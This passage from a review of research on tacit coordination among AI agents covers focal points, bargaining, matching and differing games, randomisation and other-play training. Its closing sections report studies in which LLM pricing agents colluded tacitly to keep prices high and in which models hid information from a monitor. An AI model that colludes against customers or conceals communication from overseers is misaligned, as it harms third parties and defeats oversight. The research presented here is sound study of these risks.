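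With the "culture" prompt and high reasoning, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, over 2000. It also chose red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour. These are sensible associations with Nottingham, but to coordinate, a partner has to make the same ones. To avoid this problem, Kraus and Rosenschein preferred candidates found early.

### Dividing disks when interests conflict

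In the Bargaining Table game, the players benefit from agreeing, but each wants the larger share. A blue player and an orange player have squares on a 9 × 9 board with several disks, each with a point value. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the player they assigned it to gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 percent of its value.

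With k disks, each player has 2^k possible assignments, so there are 2^(2k) joint choices. Only the 2^k where the players agree on every disk are Nash equilibria. Five disks give 1,024 joint choices and 32 equilibria. Players can settle on one of them by giving each disk to the nearer player. In one of the boards that Aharon and colleagues used, the five disks are worth 12 points in total, and this division earns each player 6. If blue claims everything while orange divides by distance, blue gets 4.8 and orange loses 1.2. If both claim everything, each loses 2.4.

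Aharon and colleagues compared GPT-oss with several other strategies, using the recorded choices of 93 university students. These are the totals when the strategy in the first column plays blue against human choices for orange:

| Blue player | Blue's points | Orange's points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Claims every disk | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Gives each disk to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
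| Agent trained on other students' choices | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Language model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

Both sides scored higher with the language model playing than with a person, and higher still with the simple distance rule. The trained agent, designed to maximise its own score, earned more than the language model and left its partner with about half as much. Its greedy strategy worked because the penalty was small. Claiming a disk is worth more on average than giving it away whenever the partner would concede it more than one time in seven. But two players who both claim everything end up with −20.8 each.

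Model size mostly affected people's scores. People earned 18.8 points against the smaller GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 against GPT-oss-120B, while each model earned about 28.5. Instructing the larger model to maximise its own payoff lowered its score to 27.3. More reasoning again made little difference. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, the models' average rose only from 28.2 to 29.0, and their partners' average fell from 24.9 to 24.6.

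### Looking for missing hikers

Aharon and colleagues also tested whether focal points help predict where missing people turn up, using 65 real cases of missing hikers. In each case, a model received a terrain map centred on the last known location or the starting point of the search, and had to name one spot where searchers would find the hiker. Four alternative prompts directed its attention to landmarks and the way people move through terrain.

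The best of the four prompts reduced the average error by only 11 metres over all 65 cases. It helped more when the hiker was found near a conspicuous feature such as a trail junction, a stream crossing or a lake. GPT-5.5 judged that 36 cases fit this description, and the average error in these fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview applied a stricter standard and chose 19, in which the average error fell from 3,086 to 2,882 metres. The improvement in GPT-5.5's set is fairly solid (p = 0.0048), but the one in Gemini's (p = 0.0257) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for having tried four prompts.

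The overall average implies that the prompt made the remaining predictions worse. By GPT-5.5's classification, the average error in the other 29 cases must have grown by about 186 metres. Searchers couldn't avoid this by using the prompt only in suitable cases, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini classified each case after seeing where the hiker was found. A lost hiker may also be injured or wandering rather than trying to guess where rescuers will look, so this tests predictions of people's movements more than tacit coordination.

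## Matching, differing and colluding among language models

Shared habits seemed to explain most of the agreement between models in Aharon and colleagues' tests. Ballestero and colleagues also tried to separate habit from reasoning by asking 16 models and 301 people in the United States twelve open questions, such as "name a colour". They compared picking with matching, as Mehta and colleagues had done, and added a third condition that rewarded players for differing. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction. They collected the answers in November 2025, so the models are older than the best current ones.

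The table shows how often two players gave the same answer. Copies are separate runs of one model that share no memory and exchange no messages.

| Players | Picking | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The reward for matching raised the agreement rate by 14 percentage points among copies of a model and by 17 among people. The larger gain doesn't mean that people reason about their partners more than models do, because people had more room to improve. Copies gained a third of a possible 42 points, while people gained a fifth of a possible 86. The agreement rate can also stay the same while the answers change. If a model always named 7 when picking and always named 1 when trying to match, its copies would agree every time in both conditions.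 The models did shift toward 1, which made up 5.8 percent of their answers when they were picking and 78.8 percent when they were trying to match.

Ballestero and colleagues also told the models to think thoroughly in the two rewarded conditions but not in the picking condition, so longer reasoning may explain part of the change.

Results also varied widely between models. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61 percent of the time when picking, 85 percent when rewarded for matching and 12 percent when rewarded for differing. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, stayed at 92 or 93 percent throughout, so its agreement looks like pure habit. Three models matched less often when rewarded for matching, including Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 89 to 79 percent.

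Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy or a person changed average agreement by at most two points, and the changes were not statistically significant. But models that do not reason step by step became noticeably better at differing when told their partner was a copy.

### Why copies struggle to differ

A divergence game rewards players for making different choices. People do well at naming different cities because different people think of different cities. Copies of a model lack this advantage, and if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, they will lose every time. In their written reasoning, the models usually looked for an obscure answer, which is sensible, but two copies can settle on the same one.

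If both players choose option k with probability p_k, they clash with probability Σ p_k². This is never less than 1/n for n options, so two copies with two options clash at least half the time. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, extended the calculation to a task in which two agents collect eight targets, and an agent gets a target only if the other does not choose it at the same time. Without clashes they finish in four steps, choosing from eight targets, then six, four and two. Agents that share the same probabilities manage this with a chance of at most

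7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

Two agents that draw from the same probabilities can at best reach this limit, whatever their model, prompt or temperature. To do better, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a role.

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. When Ballestero and colleagues set it as low as possible, copies agreed more in all three conditions, which helps them match but makes it harder to differ. Copies agreed less at the highest settings, but the change was not statistically significant. Asking a model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random reduced agreement more. Copies then agreed 12 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when simply trying to differ. Truly random picks would have agreed about 2 percent of the time, assuming full lists of 100 for every question except letters and months.

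In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, can randomise. Foster asked them to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ranging from 1 to 99 percent. When the models reasoned first, they nearly always chose the likelier letter, even when it should have come up only two-thirds of the time. Their average errors were between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points. A program that always chose the likelier letter, and split its choices evenly at 50 percent, would have an average error of 15.4 points.

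Showing the models their earlier choices made them alternate instead. With equal probabilities, five of the six models switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. Alternating gives each letter about the right total, but two copies that alternate from the same starting letter will clash every time.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what perfect randomisation would produce in samples of that size. Foster also had the models play matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by differing, so an opponent can exploit any predictable player. The models could choose whether to use the tool, and when the prizes were unequal, Gemma 4 31B did so in only 7 percent of decisions. Even with the tool available, against four of the models, an opponent who had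 studied their choices could earn roughly 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium. Haiku and Luna used the tool much more, and Foster found no reliable way to profit from their choices.

### Separating copies by role

Roles can make copies of a model act differently without any randomness, but only if the roles tell them what to do. Yuan and colleagues called one agent Leader and the other Follower. At temperature zero, no pair divided the eight targets within ten steps, with or without these names. Both agents chose the same target, clashed, and then changed their choices in the same way.

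In their solution, each agent works out whether a target needs one agent or both, then puts the targets in an order and takes the share that goes with its role. For example, the Leader might take the first target on the list and the Follower the second. The researchers compared this with other instructions, using copies of one open-weight Qwen model. The table shows how often the pair collected all eight targets.

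| What the agents do | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on what they see | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predict the partner's choice | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Choose what stands out | 47% | 42% | 50% |
| Divide the work by role | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Predicting the partner helped the agents differ but made them worse at matching. When several targets were equally prominent, each agent guessed separately which one the other would choose. The focal-point prompt from Aharon and colleagues, shown in the third row, did badly even when the agents had to meet. Perhaps the agents disagreed about which of several similar targets stood out.

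### Comparing copies with equilibrium play

Agreement rates do not show how well players do when they prefer different outcomes. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, therefore scored copies of 13 models by their joint payoff in about 53,000 one-shot games. The score is

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a ≥ N, and s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a < N,

where a is the players' joint payoff, O the best possible one and W the worst. N is the joint payoff in the least rewarding equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. A score of 1 is therefore the best possible result, 0 equals that equilibrium, and −1 is the worst.

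Suppose matching on A gives the first player 3 and the second 2, matching on B gives them 2 and 3, and failing to match gives both nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses their preferred option 60 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.2, so N is 2.4. Two copies that both choose A earn 5 together and score 1. If each chooses its preferred option, they earn nothing and score −1.

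The two hosted models did well in two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint result in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types, including the one where players must differ, and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Several of the eleven much smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. In the simplest such game, with two options and equal rewards, that means they differed less than a quarter of the time, whereas players choosing by coin toss would differ half the time.

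Copies drawing from the same probabilities cannot score much above zero in these games, so something must have distinguished the two copies of GPT-5.6 Luna for them to succeed. Sinishaw and colleagues queried one as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, and those positions may have served as roles.

The researchers also tested games between two teams of two or three agents, but left out the hosted models because of the cost. The open-weight models did much worse in these games. In the team version of the matching game, the two best models scored 0.13 with two options, and eight of the others scored below zero. With three options, nearly every model scored below zero in nearly every type of game. We don't know whether the stronger models would also fail in teams.

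### Training agents to work with strangers

Copies can use shared habits because they come from the same training, but an agent that meets a stranger can't rely on them. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, designed a training method for that case. Game-playing programs usually learn by self-play, in which a program controls both players and maximises their joint reward J(π¹, π²), where π¹ and π² are the players' strategies. This lets it settle on private conventions that no outsider would know. Other-play instead looks for the strategies

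π* = arg max E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. The program keeps meeting a partner whose labels are scrambled, so conventions that depend on labels stop paying off.

In one example, two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the last. Agents trained with self-play settle on one of the nine, but agents from different training runs match only one time in nine, for an expected reward of 0.11. Agents trained with other-play choose the 0.9 lever, because its reward distinguishes it from the others however the levers are labelled.

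Focal points such as Grand Central Station depend on names and shared associations, which other-play is designed not to use. But the 0.9 lever is also a kind of focal point, and it would satisfy Kraus and Rosenschein's uniqueness rule if the agents counted payoffs as properties.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The colours are interchangeable, so the researchers shuffled them during training. Programs trained by ordinary self-play scored 24 with themselves but only 2.5 with programs from other training runs. One used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.3, and to 22.1 with an extra training task. Twenty people from a board game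 club averaged 15.8 with an other-play program and 9.2 with a self-play one.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that other-play can still leave several equally good strategies that do not work together. In a game with two identical levers and two rounds, players who happen to match in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch. Neither plan depends on labels, but if one player repeats and the other switches, they will fail to match. Treutlein and colleagues proved that adding an agreed tie-breaking rule solves the problem as Hu and colleagues had framed it, but pointed out that the research had set out to avoid such arbitrary agreements. People would probably repeat the lever that had just worked, which is a focal point that the mathematics leaves out.

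Later methods also try to limit private conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes off-belief learning, which first trains agents to take past actions only at face value, and Any-Play, which changes the training to discourage conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) still called working with people an open problem when they released 3,079 human Hanabi games and a test with simulated human partners.

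Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that language models invent private conventions too. In one of their games, the first player sees either a cat or a dog, and both players gain 10 points if the second guesses the animal correctly and lose 10 otherwise. The first player can signal with a light, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to show the partner the animal. Strangers who each make up their own meaning for the light average zero, so they do better by showing the animal and scoring a certain 5. But Gemini 3 Pro took "light on" to mean a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each treated its own reading as natural.

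GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It showed the animal in about 5 percent of cases, down from 75 percent, and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information.

Hayler and colleagues got models to take the sure 5 points consistently by giving them all the same written principles for coordination. Such principles can also lead agents to abandon useful habits. Yuan and colleagues tested a version under which agents reject any choice based on a convention that could just as well have been reversed. On targets that the agents had to take together, those using this version succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for agents that simply acted on what they saw.

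### When agreement helps and when it harms

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect better communication to solve many coordination problems between AI systems, except in situations that require split-second decisions or where communication would take too many resources. They tested one such case by having models decide how simulated cars should make way for an emergency vehicle. Two unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40 trials. After the researchers trained one model on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left, the pair failed in 31 of 40.

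Agreement becomes a problem when people need a variety of decisions. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of employers who all screen applicants the same way, so that one mistake shuts the same person out everywhere. Investors who rely on the same signals can make prices less informative, and agents that all choose the same resource will crowd it. Using different models should help, since they clashed only 9 percent of the time when trying to differ. Giving copies of the same model different personas, based on the human participants' age, occupation and other traits, made them behave more like people, but they still clashed more often than people did.

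### Collusion without messages

Sometimes agents coordinate successfully at other people's expense. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as generally secretive cooperation that harms a third party, as when sellers keep prices high for their customers. Collusion is usually called explicit if the colluders communicate and tacit if they don't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that tacit collusion can arise when each seller watches the others' prices and concludes that competing hard will not pay.

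Collusion among sellers differs from a pure coordination game because each seller could gain by undercutting the others. We therefore can't tell from high agreement rates which models would collude. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that 25 models had similar scores in coordination games, between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 percent in games where a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner.

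Researchers study tacit collusion by having models set prices over many rounds. In the four-firm market of *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each agent sees the last 20 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits. The agents can't send messages, and their instructions are to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises experiments in which language models reached prices and profits above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. Under one prompt, the models wrote more about avoiding price wars, and under another they wrote more about undercutting. When the researchers inserted worries about price wars into the models' reasoning, prices rose, which suggests that those worries helped cause the higher prices.

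Fear of retaliation can explain why sellers keep prices high, but it may support many different prices, so the sellers still have to settle on one. A focal point or a seller that leads by example could help them do so. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that identical agents kept prices high when they gave enough weight to future profits, and that differences between agents generally weakened the collusion. Differences in model size were an exception, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Replacing one copy with a smaller model would therefore not reliably restore competition. A simple instruction to avoid collusion also affected prices in the experiments.

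Experiments in which models exchange messages, including some where they hid information from a monitor, concern explicit collusion.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from older pricing software rather than language models. After German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors, according to the study that Hammond and colleagues cite. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* puts the rise at roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three. The algorithms had no explicit communication channel.
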